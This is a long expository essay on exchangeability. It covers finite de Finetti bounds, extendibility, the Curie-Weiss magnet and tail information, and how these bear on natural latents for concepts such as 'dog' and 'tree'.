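Any outcome that has probability p without replacement has probability at least qp with replacement, because the two methods differ only when a position repeats. So the probability of any event differs between the two methods by at most 1 − q, which is at most k(k − 1)/2n. The largest such difference is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome.

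The same bound holds for any exchangeable sequence of length n, since generating one amounts to choosing a file's contents at random and then shuffling them. The mixing distribution is the distribution of the contents.

Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved this bound for samples of any kind and a second bound, ck/n, for samples that take only c different values. They also showed that neither rate can be improved. They stated the bounds as k(k − 1)/n and 2ck/n, twice as large, because they measured distance on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Later reviews sometimes mix the scales. Gavalakis and colleagues, for instance, define distance on the 0-to-2 scale but state the first bound as k(k − 1)/2n, which is correct only on the 0-to-1 scale.

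### Ten images and a hundred

Suppose the file holds 1,300 different images of one class. For ten draws the general bound is 90/2,600, or about 0.035, so the first ten images of the shuffled file are almost indistinguishable from ten independent draws. The bound exceeds 1 from 52 draws on and is 3.8 for 100 draws. It is uninformative in that range because no distance exceeds 1.

The true distance is large here, not only the bound. A hundred draws with replacement from 1,300 images include a repeat 98% of the time, while a shuffled file never repeats an image, so the distance between the two is 0.98. Diaconis and Freedman proved that when all the items are different, no mixture of i.i.d. draws comes closer to the shuffled file than drawing with replacement.

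Coarse features of the images give much better results. If we record only whether each photograph was taken indoors or outdoors, then c = 2. Repeats no longer reveal the method, and the second bound for 100 draws is 200/1,300, or 0.15.

Relative entropy, another name for Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives sharper results and has the same unit as the errors of natural latents. A. J. Stam bounded it for sampling with and without replacement in 1978. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, observed that Stam's result immediately gives a finite de Finetti theorem. For samples with c possible values, the divergence from a mixture of i.i.d. draws is at most

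(c − 1) k(k − 1) / (2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)).

This is in natural units, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For items of any kind, the divergence is at most log₂(1/q) bits, and it equals log₂(1/q) if all the items are different.

| Images drawn from 1,300 | General bound on distance | True distance, all images different | Divergence, all images different (bits) | Bound on divergence, indoor or outdoor only (bits) |
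|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.00004 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 3.8 (empty) | 0.98 | 5.6 | 0.005 |

Stam's bound grows linearly with the number of categories. With 1,300 categories, one for each image, the bound for 100 draws is 5.9 bits, close to the true divergence of 5.6 bits. A larger file doesn't reduce the divergence if the number of draws grows in proportion. For example, if the feature has two reasonably common values, drawing half the file gives a divergence of about 0.14 bits however large the file is.

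*Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (Ye, Bergh and Datta, 2026) proves a result that covers individual outcomes as well as averages. It shows that some mixture gives every outcome at least 1 − ck/n times its true probability. For 100 indoor-or-outdoor labels, no sequence loses more than about 15% of its probability, whereas the older guarantee, which uses q, would allow a loss of 98%.

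### The latent is the file itself

In a finite de Finetti theorem, the file's contents are the variable that makes the draws nearly independent. Given the contents, each draw on its own is equally likely to be any of the 1,300 images. The mediation error of the contents is therefore the divergence between drawing without replacement and drawing with replacement. The table lists this as 0.05 bits for ten images and 5.6 bits for 100.

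Redundancy fails because ten images reveal little about which other 1,290 are in the file. Even if the shuffled file is split into two halves of 650, an observer who sees one half doesn't know which images are in the other. But given the file's contents, one half determines which images are in the other, just as an observer who knew the total number of heads could find one batch's count by subtracting the other's. The mediation error between the halves is therefore log₂ of the number of ways to choose 650 images from 1,300, or about 1,294 bits.

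A coarser summary, such as the share of indoor photographs, can work better. Either of two batches of 50 images would be enough to estimate the share to within about seven percentage points, and the batches would be almost independent given the share.

These calculations don't depend on what is in the file. Shuffling would also make the file exchangeable if the 1,300 bicycle images were replaced with 1,300 unrelated items, such as a tax form, a recording of a wren and a recipe for soup. The bound for ten draws would still be 0.035, and the latent would still be a list of the contents. The exchangeability comes from the shuffle, so the theorem applies equally to both files and cannot be evidence that bicycles form a natural category.

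Shuffling can also hide a pattern that matters. A year of daily temperatures from one city is not exchangeable in its original order, because warm days tend to follow warm days and July differs from January. Shuffling makes the temperatures exchangeable, and a few readings from the shuffled file look like independent draws from the year's temperatures. This doesn't help predict tomorrow's temperature, because tomorrow is not a random draw from last year.

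Statisticians who generalize from a sample to a population face the same gap. Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’*, needs two conditions to predict the value for a member of the population outside the sample. These are exchangeability and "ignorability", which roughly means that how members got into the sample gives no information about their values. Shuffling the sample afterwards does not make either condition hold for the population.

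### Could the file go on?

We have to assume that more samples of the same sort could extend the file. Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, call a sequence of n exchangeable samples N-extendible if it has the same distribution as the first n members of an exchangeable sequence of length N. "Infinitely extendible" means the same as "infinitely exchangeable".

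A shuffled file with known contents cannot be extended by even one sample, unless all its items are identical. Suppose a deck of ten cards always contains exactly five reds, and an eleventh card could be added without breaking exchangeability. Then any ten of the eleven cards would also contain exactly five reds. Removing a red card leaves one fewer red than removing a black card, so all eleven cards would have to be the same colour, which contradicts there being five reds among the first ten.

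To treat the file as the start of something longer, an observer must therefore be uncertain about its contents in the right way. *Leveraged Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent requirement, that the probabilities assigned to sequences of different lengths must be consistent. The probabilities for 1,300 images must be those you get by taking the probabilities for 1,301 and summing over every possible last image, and the same must hold for every other length.

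With two cards, if the number of reds is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, two reds have probability ⅓ and each mixed order has probability ⅙. The first two draws from the Pólya urn have the same probabilities, and those draws can continue for ever. But if the number of reds is always 1, no third card can be added while keeping the sequence exchangeable.

Konstantopoulos and Yuan found a general test for whether n samples are N-extendible. Any bounded numerical score for n samples can be averaged over all the ways of picking n items from a set of N. The samples are N-extendible exactly when, for every such score, their expected score lies within the range that this average takes over all possible sets. For two cards, let the score be 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match. Among any three cards of two colours, at most two of the three pairs differ, so the average is never more than ⅔.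 The red and black cards always differ, so their expected score is 1 and they are not 3-extendible.

Non-negative correlation is necessary for infinite extendibility, but with three or more samples it is not sufficient. Suppose a dealer tosses a fair coin to decide between shuffling three black cards and shuffling two reds with one black. The colors of any two cards have a correlation of +¼. The three cards sometimes include two reds but never three. No mixture of coins can produce this, because any coin that can land red twice can also land red three times.

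The blog post *deFinetti’s Theorem Part II* notes that the share of exchangeable distributions that are infinitely extendible falls very quickly as the sequence gets longer. For cards of two colours, one can calculate this share by picking the probabilities for the number of reds uniformly at random. It is two-thirds for two cards, 30% for three, 9% for four and about two in 100 million for ten. Nobody's beliefs about photographs come from such a random choice, but the figures show how much stronger a condition extendibility is than exchangeability.

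In practice, a very long extension is nearly as good as an infinite one. If the 1,300 images are exchangeable members of a pool of N images, N replaces 1,300 in the denominator of the bound. The bound for 100 images drops from 3.8 to 0.005 with a pool of a million. Treating the whole file as nearly i.i.d., to within 0.01, would require a pool of about 84 million images.

The latent also changes, from a list of these 1,300 images to the contents of the pool. Over all 1,300 images, the mediation error is about 1,869 bits when the latent is the file's own contents, and at most 0.0012 bits when it is the contents of a pool of a billion images. Both halves of the file are now samples from the same larger source, so each provides evidence about it, as two batches of flips do about a coin.

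### How the assumption fails

Some files are already complete. The flags of the 50 US states can be shuffled, but there is no 51st flag of the same sort to draw. A collection with one photograph of every dog breed is complete in the same way.

Quotas cause a less obvious failure. Suppose a curator builds many files of 100 photographs and tries to make each file half indoor and half outdoor. If the photographs were independent, with even odds, the number of indoor ones would have a standard deviation of 5 from file to file. Uncertainty about the true share could only increase the spread. If the standard deviation is actually 1, the photographs are negatively correlated, at about −0.0097. By Kerns and Székely's formula for the variance of a sum, an exchangeable sequence with this correlation can have at most 104 photographs, because the variance for a longer one would be negative. The check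 needs several files made by the same procedure, since draws from a single shuffled file of known contents are always negatively correlated.

Other failures come from change over time. Comparing early items with late ones can reveal them, but this requires the file in its original order. If photographs from the first year are darker than those from the fifth, there is no reason to expect photographs from the sixth year to resemble a random draw from the file.

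The most direct check is to collect more samples. Suppose we add 1,300 new photographs to the old ones and measure some feature, such as average brightness, in each group. We then divide the 2,600 photographs into two equal groups at random several thousand times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one between the old and new photographs. If it almost never is, the old and new photographs are not exchangeable, and the file did not extend exchangeably even to twice its length. If it often is, the assumption has passed a test of one feature over one extension, but a different feature might still separate the groups.

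## A magnet in which every spin acts on every other

In the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, exchangeability comes from the physics rather than from shuffling, as it does in a shuffled file. The model has N small magnets, called spins, which each point up (+1) or down (−1), and every spin pulls equally on every other. No two spins are nearer to each other than any other two, so swapping any two makes no difference.

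Pierre Curie introduced the Curie-Weiss model in 1895 and Pierre Weiss refined it in 1907, according to *A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (Barhoumi-Andréani, Butzek and Eichelsbacher, 2023). It was meant to explain why magnetic alloys change their behaviour abruptly at a certain temperature. Physicists now treat it as a simplification of the Ising model, in which the spins sit on a grid and each interacts only with its neighbours.

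### The energy

Write σᵢ for the value of spin i and S for the sum of all N spins. The energy of an arrangement is

E = −S²/2N.

Multiplying out the square shows that each pair of spins contributes −σᵢσⱼ/N, so a pair that agrees has less energy than a pair that disagrees. The division by N keeps the total pull on one spin about the same however large the magnet is. At temperature T, an arrangement has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). With β = 1/T, the inverse temperature,

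P(σ₁, …, σ_N) = e^(βS²/2N) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0, the spins are independent fair coins. As β grows and the magnet cools, arrangements in which most spins agree become more likely.

The probability of a configuration depends only on the sum of its spins, so the spins are exchangeable. Because N is finite, exchangeability alone does not guarantee that they are a mixture of i.i.d. spins, and two exchangeable cards, for example, can fail to be one. For this magnet, however, we can write the mixture out.

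### Replacing the pull with a field

The difficulty is the square in the exponent, which ties every spin to every other. A fact about the normal curve removes it. For any number a,

e^(a²/2) = (1/√2π) ∫ e^(−z²/2 + az) dz.

This holds because the exponent on the right equals a²/2 − (z − a)²/2. The factor exp(a²/2) comes out of the integral, leaving a normal curve centred on a, which has a total area of 1.

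Now let a = S√(β/N), so that the left-hand side is e^(βS²/2N), and write y for z√(β/N). The term az becomes yS, which is yσ₁ + … + yσ_N, and its exponential splits into one factor for each spin:

e^(βS²/2N) ∝ ∫ e^(−Ny²/2β) · e^(yσ₁) · … · e^(yσ_N) dy.

The factors are not yet probabilities, because the values of e^(yσ) for up and down add up to e^y + e^(−y), or 2 cosh y. Dividing each factor by 2 cosh y, and multiplying the rest by (2 cosh y)^N to compensate, gives

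P(σ₁, …, σ_N) = ∫ q(y) · [e^(yσ₁)/(2 cosh y)] · … · [e^(yσ_N)/(2 cosh y)] dy,

where q(y) is proportional to e^(−Ny²/2β) (cosh y)^N.

This magnet is exactly a mixture of i.i.d. spins for every N and every β above 0. Given the latent y, the spins are independent, and y acts on each of them as a magnetic field. Each spin then has mean tanh y and points up with probability (1 + tanh y)/2. Physicists call the step that introduces y the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation, and Barhoumi-Andréani and colleagues point out that it amounts to calculating de Finetti's mixing distribution.

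The N spins are therefore infinitely exchangeable, since one can keep drawing spins in the same field indefinitely. Liggett, Steif and Tóth (2007), in *Statistical mechanical systems on complete graphs, infinite exchangeability, finite extensions*, point out that the longer sequence is usually not a larger Curie-Weiss magnet, because the first n spins of a large magnet generally don't have the distribution of a small one, whatever the strength of the interaction. The extension is also not unique, since the distribution of N spins doesn't determine every detail of the mixing distribution. Liggett and colleagues also extended the method to spins that take several values or point in any direction on a sphere.

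### Up or down

For large N, nearly all the weight of q(y) lies where y²/2β − ln(cosh y) is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = β tanh y. If m = tanh y is the average spin, this becomes

m = tanh(βm).

The other spins exert a field βm on each spin, and the spin's average response to that field must equal m. When β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0.

At β = 1.5 there are three solutions. Starting from a guess of 0.5 and applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.64, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.84, and the values settle at about 0.859. By symmetry, −0.859 is also a solution. The third solution, m = 0, is at the dip between the two peaks of the density q. In a magnet of 1,000 spins, q is about 10⁵⁰ times higher at the peaks than at the dip.

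A large magnet at β = 1.5 thus behaves almost as if someone had tossed a fair coin to choose a direction and then set each spin independently, with a 93% chance of pointing that way. The latent is the chosen direction, which has only two possible values.

An observer can infer the magnet's direction from any sizeable block of spins by majority vote. With k spins, the chance of getting the wrong direction is at most (1 − m²)^(k/2). A single spin gives the wrong direction 7% of the time and leaves 0.37 bits of uncertainty. Eleven spins give it about once in 24,000 tries, and 101 spins less than once in 10²⁹. The redundancy error therefore goes to zero as blocks grow, whereas half a bit remained for a coin's bias, because the direction has only two possible values and the bias always has finer digits to resolve.

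### How large a block can be

Mediation sets a limit in the other direction. The field deviates slightly from whichever of its two peaks it is near, and this deviation affects every spin at once. When the direction is known, the average spin that the field favours still varies by about 0.41/√N.

*When does the chaos in the Curie-Weiss model stop to propagate?* (Jalowy, Kabluchko and colleagues, 2023) works out when this matters, using "chaos" in its traditional sense of independence. The block's distribution approaches the two-coin mixture if the block is a vanishing fraction of the magnet, however many spins it contains. It does not if the block is a fixed fraction α, because the number of up spins then varies more than it would with either coin. At β = 1.5 the variance is 1 + 0.65α times what the coin would give. The table uses the paper's formula for the distance, and a normal approximation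 for the information that two separate blocks share once the direction is known.

| Share of the magnet in each block | Distance of one block from the two-coin mixture | Bits shared by two blocks, given the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.00003 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.045 |
| 100% | 0.12 | – |

These limiting values for large N depend on the fraction of spins, not the number. Two halves of a magnet share 0.045 bits given the direction, whether it has ten thousand spins or ten billion. The direction is therefore a very good natural latent between halves of the magnet, and an almost perfect one between blocks of 1%.

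A description of the whole magnet has to let the biases of the two coins vary. Jalowy, Kabluchko and Löwe (2024), in *Propagation of chaos and residual dependence in Gibbs measures on finite sets*, add a random shift of order 1/√N to each coin's bias and prove that the relative entropy between this mixture and the whole magnet goes to zero as N grows. Their result also covers models whose spins take more than two values.

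The right latent depends on temperature. At β = 0.5, two halves of the magnet have only 0.085 bits of mutual information, so a constant is nearly a natural latent. The field still contributes to S, the total magnetisation. Barhoumi-Andréani and colleagues split the variance of S/√N, which is 1/(1 − β), into 1 from the independent spins and β/(1 − β) from the field, so at β = 0.5 each contributes half.

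At the critical point, β = 1, the field is centred on zero but typically differs from it by about N^(−1/4), far more than the usual 1/√N, so neither a constant nor a direction is enough. *When does propagation of chaos in the critical Curie-Weiss model stop?* (Gantert, Löwe and Schnappinger, 2026) shows how this affects a block of k spins. The field shifts the block's total by about k/N^(1/4), while the total of k independent spins would vary by about √k. The shift is negligible when k is much smaller than √N, comparable to that variation when k is near √N, and dominant above that. In a magnet of a million spins, √N is 1,000, so a block of 30 spins behaves much like 30 fair coins, but a block of 100,000 behaves very differently from fair coins.

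By a rough calculation from the limiting distribution of the field, two halves of this million-spin magnet share about 4 bits. The direction can account for at most one of them, and the amount grows by one bit each time the magnet becomes 16 times larger. The latent therefore has to be the field itself, with the same half-bit redundancy error as the coin's bias. Proponents of natural latents have suggested defining a phase change this way, as a point where the natural latents themselves change and not only their values.

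### Spins that repel

Reversing the sign of the energy gives pairs of spins lower energy when they point in opposite directions. The spins are still exchangeable, but they are no longer a mixture of i.i.d. spins.

With two spins and β = 1, the repelling magnet has opposite spins 73% of the time, a correlation of −0.46. This negative correlation rules out a mixture, as it did for the red and black cards. The normal-curve identity also fails, because a negative exponent would require an imaginary a, and the factors for the separate spins would then be complex numbers instead of probabilities.

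Liggett and colleagues argue by comparing the probabilities of whole patterns. In a mixture of coins, a pattern that contains both ups and downs cannot be more probable than both all-up and all-down. A coin with a good chance of producing up-up-down in that order must favour up, so it is even more likely to produce up-up-up. In a repelling magnet, mixed patterns have sums closer to zero, so they are more probable than the unanimous ones.

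They also calculated how far a sequence of spins can be extended when the spins weakly tend to point in opposite directions. Suppose each pair of spins multiplies the probability of an arrangement by e^(Jσᵢσⱼ), with J slightly below zero. The spins can then be the start of an exchangeable sequence of at most about 1/|J| spins. For example, ten spins with J = −0.001 could be the first ten of roughly 1,000.

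Attraction does not guarantee a mixture either. Liggett and colleagues add a term to the energy that involves three spins at a time, and physicists would still call the resulting magnet attracting, or ferromagnetic. If this term is strong enough, a spin is more likely to point up when two others both point down than when one of them points up. With a mixture of coins, another spin pointing up can never make the next one less likely to point up, because it is always evidence for a coin that favours up.

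### A grid with neighbours

In the ordinary Ising model, the spins sit on a two- or three-dimensional grid and only adjacent pairs contribute to the energy. These spins are not exchangeable, because swapping two distant spins gives both new neighbours, which can change the energy.

At low temperatures, most of the spins in the grid still point the same way. An observer who measures one small chunk learns this direction and can predict that most spins in a distant chunk point the same way. Given this direction, distant chunks are nearly independent, so the direction is a natural latent between them, as it is between blocks of the Curie-Weiss magnet.

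Given the direction, chunks of the grid have to be far apart to be nearly independent, whereas chunks of the Curie-Weiss magnet only have to be small compared with the whole. In the grid, adjacent spins remain correlated after the direction is known, and the correlation fades with the distance between them. In the Curie-Weiss magnet, any two spins have the same correlation given the direction, about 0.65/N at β = 1.5, which is less than one in a million for a million spins. These correlations have a noticeable combined effect only in blocks that make up a sizeable part of the magnet.

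In both models, knowing the direction has nearly the same effect as switching on a weak external field. In a Curie-Weiss magnet of a million spins at β = 1.5, the sum S is near either 859,000 or −859,000, give or take about 660. Suppose a weak field multiplies the probability of every arrangement by e^(S/30,000), before rescaling. This factor varies by only about 2% within either peak, but it makes the upward peak about e^57 times as likely as the downward one. The result is practically the same as the original distribution given that the magnet points up.

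On the grid, conditioning on the consensus direction does not create new long-range connections, because the extra factor acts on each spin separately. Someone who knows that direction can work out the probabilities in one chunk from its surroundings, without modelling the rest of the grid. The argument is informal, and it requires the two peaks to be much further apart than they are wide, so it does not apply at the critical temperature.

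### What remains far away, and what remains at the end

In both the grid and the exchangeable sequence, the parts share a variable that no finite number of them can alter. Erasing any bounded region of an infinite grid leaves the consensus direction intact, and spins arbitrarily far out still reveal it. The direction is therefore tail information, like the long-run fraction of heads in an endless run of flips. Lanford and Ruelle (1969), in *Observables at Infinity and States with Short Range Correlations in Statistical Mechanics*, studied quantities measurable outside every bounded region. They define a state as having short-range correlations if all such quantities are constant, and they characterise these states by a cluster property, which roughly means that what happens in one region is independent of what happens far enough away.

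One theorem covers both cases. It starts from rules that fix the probabilities within a finite part of a system, given information about the rest:

- For the grid, the rule is that, given all the spins outside a finite region, an arrangement inside it has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T).
- For the coin, the rule is that, given all the later flips and the number of heads among the first n, every order of the first n is equally likely. This is exchangeability in another form.

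Friedli and Velenik explain in *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures* (2017) why physicists need such rules. The formula for a finite magnet uses its total energy, which is not well defined for an infinite grid. Rules for finite regions still make sense there, and Friedli and Velenik credit this approach to Dobrushin, Lanford and Ruelle.

Several distributions can obey the same rules. In the grid at low temperature, one distribution has most spins up and another has most spins down. For the coin, each possible bias gives a different distribution. Any mixture of distributions that obey the rules also obeys them. The distributions that are not mixtures of any others are called extreme.

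By the theorem, every distribution that obeys the rules is a mixture of extreme ones, in exactly one way. All the tail information is constant in an extreme distribution, so learning it identifies one extreme distribution in the mixture. For exchangeable sequences, the extreme distributions are the i.i.d. ones, and the theorem becomes de Finetti's. For the grid, they are the pure phases, such as "mostly up", in which distant regions are independent.

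Eugene Dynkin stated this in general form in *Sufficient statistics and extreme points* (1978). Lauritzen (1980), in *Examples of extreme point models in statistics*, collected statistical models with the same structure, including de Finetti's. Nguyen and Zessin (1977), in *Martin-Dynkin Boundary of Mixed Poisson Processes*, applied ideas from physics to a statistical model. They considered points scattered at random in space with an unknown density, and characterised them by rules of the kind that Hans-Otto Georgii had introduced for interacting particles. The density corresponds to the coin's bias.

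*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) relates de Finetti's theorem to a result about stationary processes, whose probabilities do not change over time. Every stationary process is a mixture of processes whose long-run averages are constant, and exchangeable sequences are a special case of stationary processes.

The theorem guarantees less for the grid than for the coin. Under an extreme distribution of exchangeable samples, any two samples are independent, but under an extreme distribution of a grid, a region is independent only of what is far enough away. The two notions of "far" therefore give different forms of mediation.

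### Wentworth's condition for infinite systems

In 2022 Wentworth tried to define an abstraction as the smallest mediator of a set of variables, the one that every other mediator determines. He found that such a latent often doesn't exist, because a few of the variables may have something in common that the rest lack. For infinite systems he therefore proposed a weaker condition, that given the latent, any finite set of the variables must share less than some small number of bits, ε, with all but a finite number of the others.

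For example, suppose that in an endless row of random bits, the first equals the second, the third equals the fourth, and so on. The latent would have to include the shared bit of every pair to meet the exact requirement. Under the weaker condition, a constant latent is enough, because each bit depends on only one other.

Wentworth argued that, when each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours, the smallest latent of this kind is the tail information, which is what one can still recover after discarding any finite set of variables. He expected the same to hold in systems without neighbours, but he did not have even a sketch of a proof.

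Exchangeable sequences are a good test because no sample in them has neighbours. The directing distribution meets the condition without exception and is tail information. The remaining question is whether every other latent that meets the condition must determine the directing distribution.

It does, and the argument has three steps. Let Λ be any latent that meets the condition, A the first n samples, and T a piece of tail information, such as whether a coin's bias is above ½.

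1. Given Λ, A shares less than ε bits with all the other samples once we remove some finite set of them.
2. The samples that are left still determine T, so A shares less than ε bits with T given Λ.
3. This is true however large n is, and the whole sequence determines T. The whole sequence therefore shares with T all the uncertainty about T that remains given Λ, so H(T | Λ) is at most ε.

None of these steps uses exchangeability. Without it, one also has to show that the tail information itself meets the condition. Write Rₙ for all the variables after position n, and now let A be any fixed finite set of variables, each with finitely many possible values. Given all the tail information, A and Rₙ share

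H(A | tail) − H(A | Rₙ)

bits, because Rₙ already contains the tail information. As n grows, Rₙ contains less and less, until only the tail information is left. A convergence theorem of Paul Lévy's implies that H(A | Rₙ) rises to H(A | tail), so the difference eventually falls below any ε. Wentworth's expectation is therefore correct for any endless list of variables with finitely many values, with or without locality.

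The proof depends on reading the condition as requiring a finite set to be nearly independent of all the remaining variables jointly. The result would fail if the set only had to be nearly independent of each one separately. For example, suppose a coin is drawn from a bag of two, with biases 0.49 and 0.51. Knowing which coin was drawn gives only 0.0003 bits of information about any single flip, so a constant latent would satisfy this weaker condition with ε = 0.001. Yet the first 100,000 flips identify the coin almost perfectly, and they share nearly a full bit of information with the flips that follow.

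The result guarantees only that the number of exceptions is finite, so there could be one or a trillion. In a grid the exceptions are the nearby spins, but in a system without distance nothing indicates which variables they are.

### What distance supplied

Tail information can also miss something that large finite blocks share. As the critical Curie-Weiss magnet grows, any fixed number of its spins become independent fair coins in the limit, so the limiting infinite sequence has no tail information and its smallest latent is a constant. But two halves of any large critical magnet share several bits, and they share more as the magnet grows. At β = 1.5 the limit is more informative, because its tail information includes the direction of the magnetization.

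Distance also provides a range of scales. In a grid, some facts about a patch may be useful ten spins away but not a thousand spins away. For example, a small cluster of reversed spins is informative about nearby spins but not about those on the far side of the grid. Exchangeable samples have no such middle range, because each sample is equally informative about every other.

A large Curie-Weiss magnet also has no local structure between the short description and the individual spins. Once someone knows the direction, looking at a thousand other spins barely improves a prediction about one spin, whereas in the grid, looking at the spin's neighbours still helps.

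The grid and the Curie-Weiss magnet each have an energy function, from which we can work out which parts are independent given the latent. A collection of photographs has no energy function, so anyone who treats the photographs as equally far apart has to justify that symmetry some other way.

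## A thousand dogs and a forest of mixed trees

Dogs have no energy function either, so we can't use physics to tell which dogs are independent of each other. People still separate what they know about dogs in general, which helps with the next dog they meet, from the details of the neighbour's terrier, which mostly don't. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between large sets of dogs, much as a die's bias is one between two batches of rolls.

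### Sets of dogs

The observed parts in this proposal are two or more non-overlapping sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs, picked at random without sorting by breed. Each set gives roughly the same estimate of what dogs are like, and given those general properties, the sets are nearly independent. If each part were a single dog, redundancy would fail, because dogs usually have four legs but the one an observer meets may have three.

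The sets have to be large because some general facts are about rare things. Suppose one dog in 200 has three legs. A set of 100 dogs contains no three-legged dog 61% of the time, so someone who saw only that set might conclude that every dog has four legs. A set of 1,000 contains about five, and a set of 10,000 gives the rate to within about 14% of its true value. Estimating the average weight takes far fewer dogs. If weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg, 100 dogs give the average to within 1.5 kg. So the size of the sets determines which facts about dogs the latent can include.

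A reader of an earlier mathematical essay by Wentworth and Lorell raised the same difficulty about average personality differences between men and women, which nobody could learn by meeting one man and one woman. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation on some trait, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group only 64% of the time. With 1,000 people from each group, the difference is clear, because chance moves the gap between the averages by only about 0.045 standard deviations.

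The sets must also be independent given the general facts, and close relatives in different sets can break this independence. Two littermates share genes and an upbringing that no general fact about dogs accounts for, much as neighbouring spins in a grid stay correlated once the direction is known. Choosing the sets at random from a large population rarely puts relatives in different sets. With half a billion dogs and litters of six, two random sets of 1,000 would split a pair of littermates about once in 100 tries, while two sets from the same kennel would split many pairs.

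### A latent that nobody knows in full

The general properties of dogs include a consensus genome, meaning the most common letter at each of about 2.4 billion positions, which would fill about 600 megabytes. Nobody remembers it, and people had a concept of dogs for thousands of years before anyone could read a genome.

People rely on the assumption that some such variable exists. A vet who sees a dog fall ill after eating grapes warns other owners, without knowing what in a dog's body makes grapes harmful. She treats the illness as evidence about something that dogs share, and the same dog's limp as a detail about that dog. A gambler can likewise learn from a bent coin's flips without knowing its exact bias. The proposal explicitly leaves open why minds with small memories should organize their knowledge around variables they can't fully know.

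Language suggests part of the answer. A child learns what "dog" refers to from about one to five examples. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting such images into "dog" and "not dog", far too many for a few examples to single one out. The child must already have a short list of candidate categories, and other people must have nearly the same list even though they have seen different dogs. A candidate therefore has to be something people can estimate from any typical collection of dogs, which is the redundancy condition. If people also want words to carry as much information as possible, they should prefer the largest redundant variable, which is a natural latent whenever a natural latent exists.

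This argument shows that the list is short, but not that the world shortens it. A reader pointed out that a neural network with a trillion 64-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(64 trillion) rules, a vanishing fraction of the total. By this count, most of the narrowing happens when someone chooses the network's design, before training begins. Similarly, two people might agree about dogs partly because they have similar brains.

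### Rows and columns

In a spreadsheet of animals, each row can be an animal and each column a feature, such as weight, ear shape or a stretch of DNA. The general properties of dogs are a latent across rows, because they explain what many different animals have in common.

A latent across columns belongs to a single row. Any panel of a car's body reveals the car's colour, and any leaf of a tree reveals the tree's genome, whether or not other cars or trees exist. Whether an animal is a dog is also a latent across columns. Its face, bark, fur and genome each reveal the answer, and many of these features are roughly independent once you know it.

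A noun draws on both latents. The latent across columns supplies an animal's label, "dog", and the latent across rows supplies what that label implies, such as a likely weight and a tendency to chase squirrels.

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* tests labels on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers, which records the length and width of each flower's sepals and petals. The essay fits the same clustering model twice from different starting points, calls the runs Alice and Bob, and checks whether Alice's cluster label for a flower determines Bob's. The redundancy errors come from leaving out one measurement at a time. The largest is for petal width, at 0.09 bits in Alice's run and 0.18 in Bob's. By the theory, these errors together imply that either label leaves at most about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the other. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits, out of 1.57 bits in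 each label.

The two runs therefore found nearly the same categories, but the test was easy, most importantly because Alice and Bob received the same four columns. The mediation error was zero only because the model assumes that the measurements are independent within a cluster, whereas in real flowers of one species, longer petals tend to be wider. The guarantee also requires both runs to make the same predictions about new flowers, which they did only approximately.

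The same essay sketches how a word such as "teacup" might build on both constructions. A rigid cup keeps its shape as it moves, so its shape is a latent across moments in time. Many cups have similar shapes, and the noun refers to the cluster that those shapes form. Verbs work similarly. The path of a falling cup is a latent across its particles, and "free fall" refers to a cluster of such paths.

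In later work the same researchers looked for nouns across rows instead. To find the category of mai tais, a mind would search for sets of drinks that share a latent, such as a typical chemical composition that it could estimate well by studying one or a few of them closely. The researchers now think latents across rows suit nouns and latents across columns suit adjectives. They acknowledge that their two accounts of nouns are not equivalent. Adjectives raise another problem, because although the colour of one car is a latent across that car's panels, calling both the car and an apple "red" requires columns that mean the same thing in both rows.

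The choice of columns matters even for a single dog. If each column describes one atom, the strong redundancy condition fails, because a carbon atom in a dog could just as well be in a cat, so no column reveals that the atoms make up a dog. The weak condition, which leaves out one atom at a time, is too lenient, since one can lose far more than an atom and still recognize the dog. Wentworth has suggested an intermediate condition, that a random 2% of the atoms should usually be enough to identify the dog. Its known flaw is that one can spread a secret across many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it and any smaller share reveals nothing, although each variable then has to hold an enormous amount of information. Limiting the size of the variables might rule out such cases, but nobody has proved it.

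### Firs among the trees

Firs resemble one another in ways that facts about trees in general don't explain. Suppose the average height of a species typically differs by 10 metres from the average across all species, and individual trees typically differ by 3 metres from the average for their species. Given the average across all species, the heights of two firs have a correlation of 100/109, or 0.92, and share 1.3 bits of information, while the heights of a fir and an acacia share none. The general facts about trees therefore do not mediate between individual trees.

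Adding the average height of firs to the latent makes the firs independent, but the larger latent is not redundant, because an observer who sees only an acacia can't work out how tall firs are. Single trees from a mixed forest have no good natural latent.

Large sets do have a natural latent. A comment on *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives the example of dividing the S&P 500 into two halves, each with plenty of companies from every sector. The latent is the average change in share price for each sector. An observer can learn these averages from either half, and once they are known, the price of one health-care company gives no further information about the price of another. Likewise, either of two random sets of 1,000 trees is enough to learn how common each species is and how tall its trees grow.

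However, that latent describes the forest, not trees in general. As with the shuffled file, the method would work just as well on a population that is half dogs and half tax forms. Finding a natural latent is evidence that the objects belong together when the observed parts are single objects, but not when they are large random sets, because almost any population has a natural latent over such sets.

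### Allowing exceptions

Wentworth noticed the problem of species in 2022, and it was one reason he proposed a weaker independence condition for infinite systems, which permits finitely many exceptions. This works for small groups, so the concept of a tree doesn't have to account for two saplings from the same parent or a rare species with only fifty trees left.

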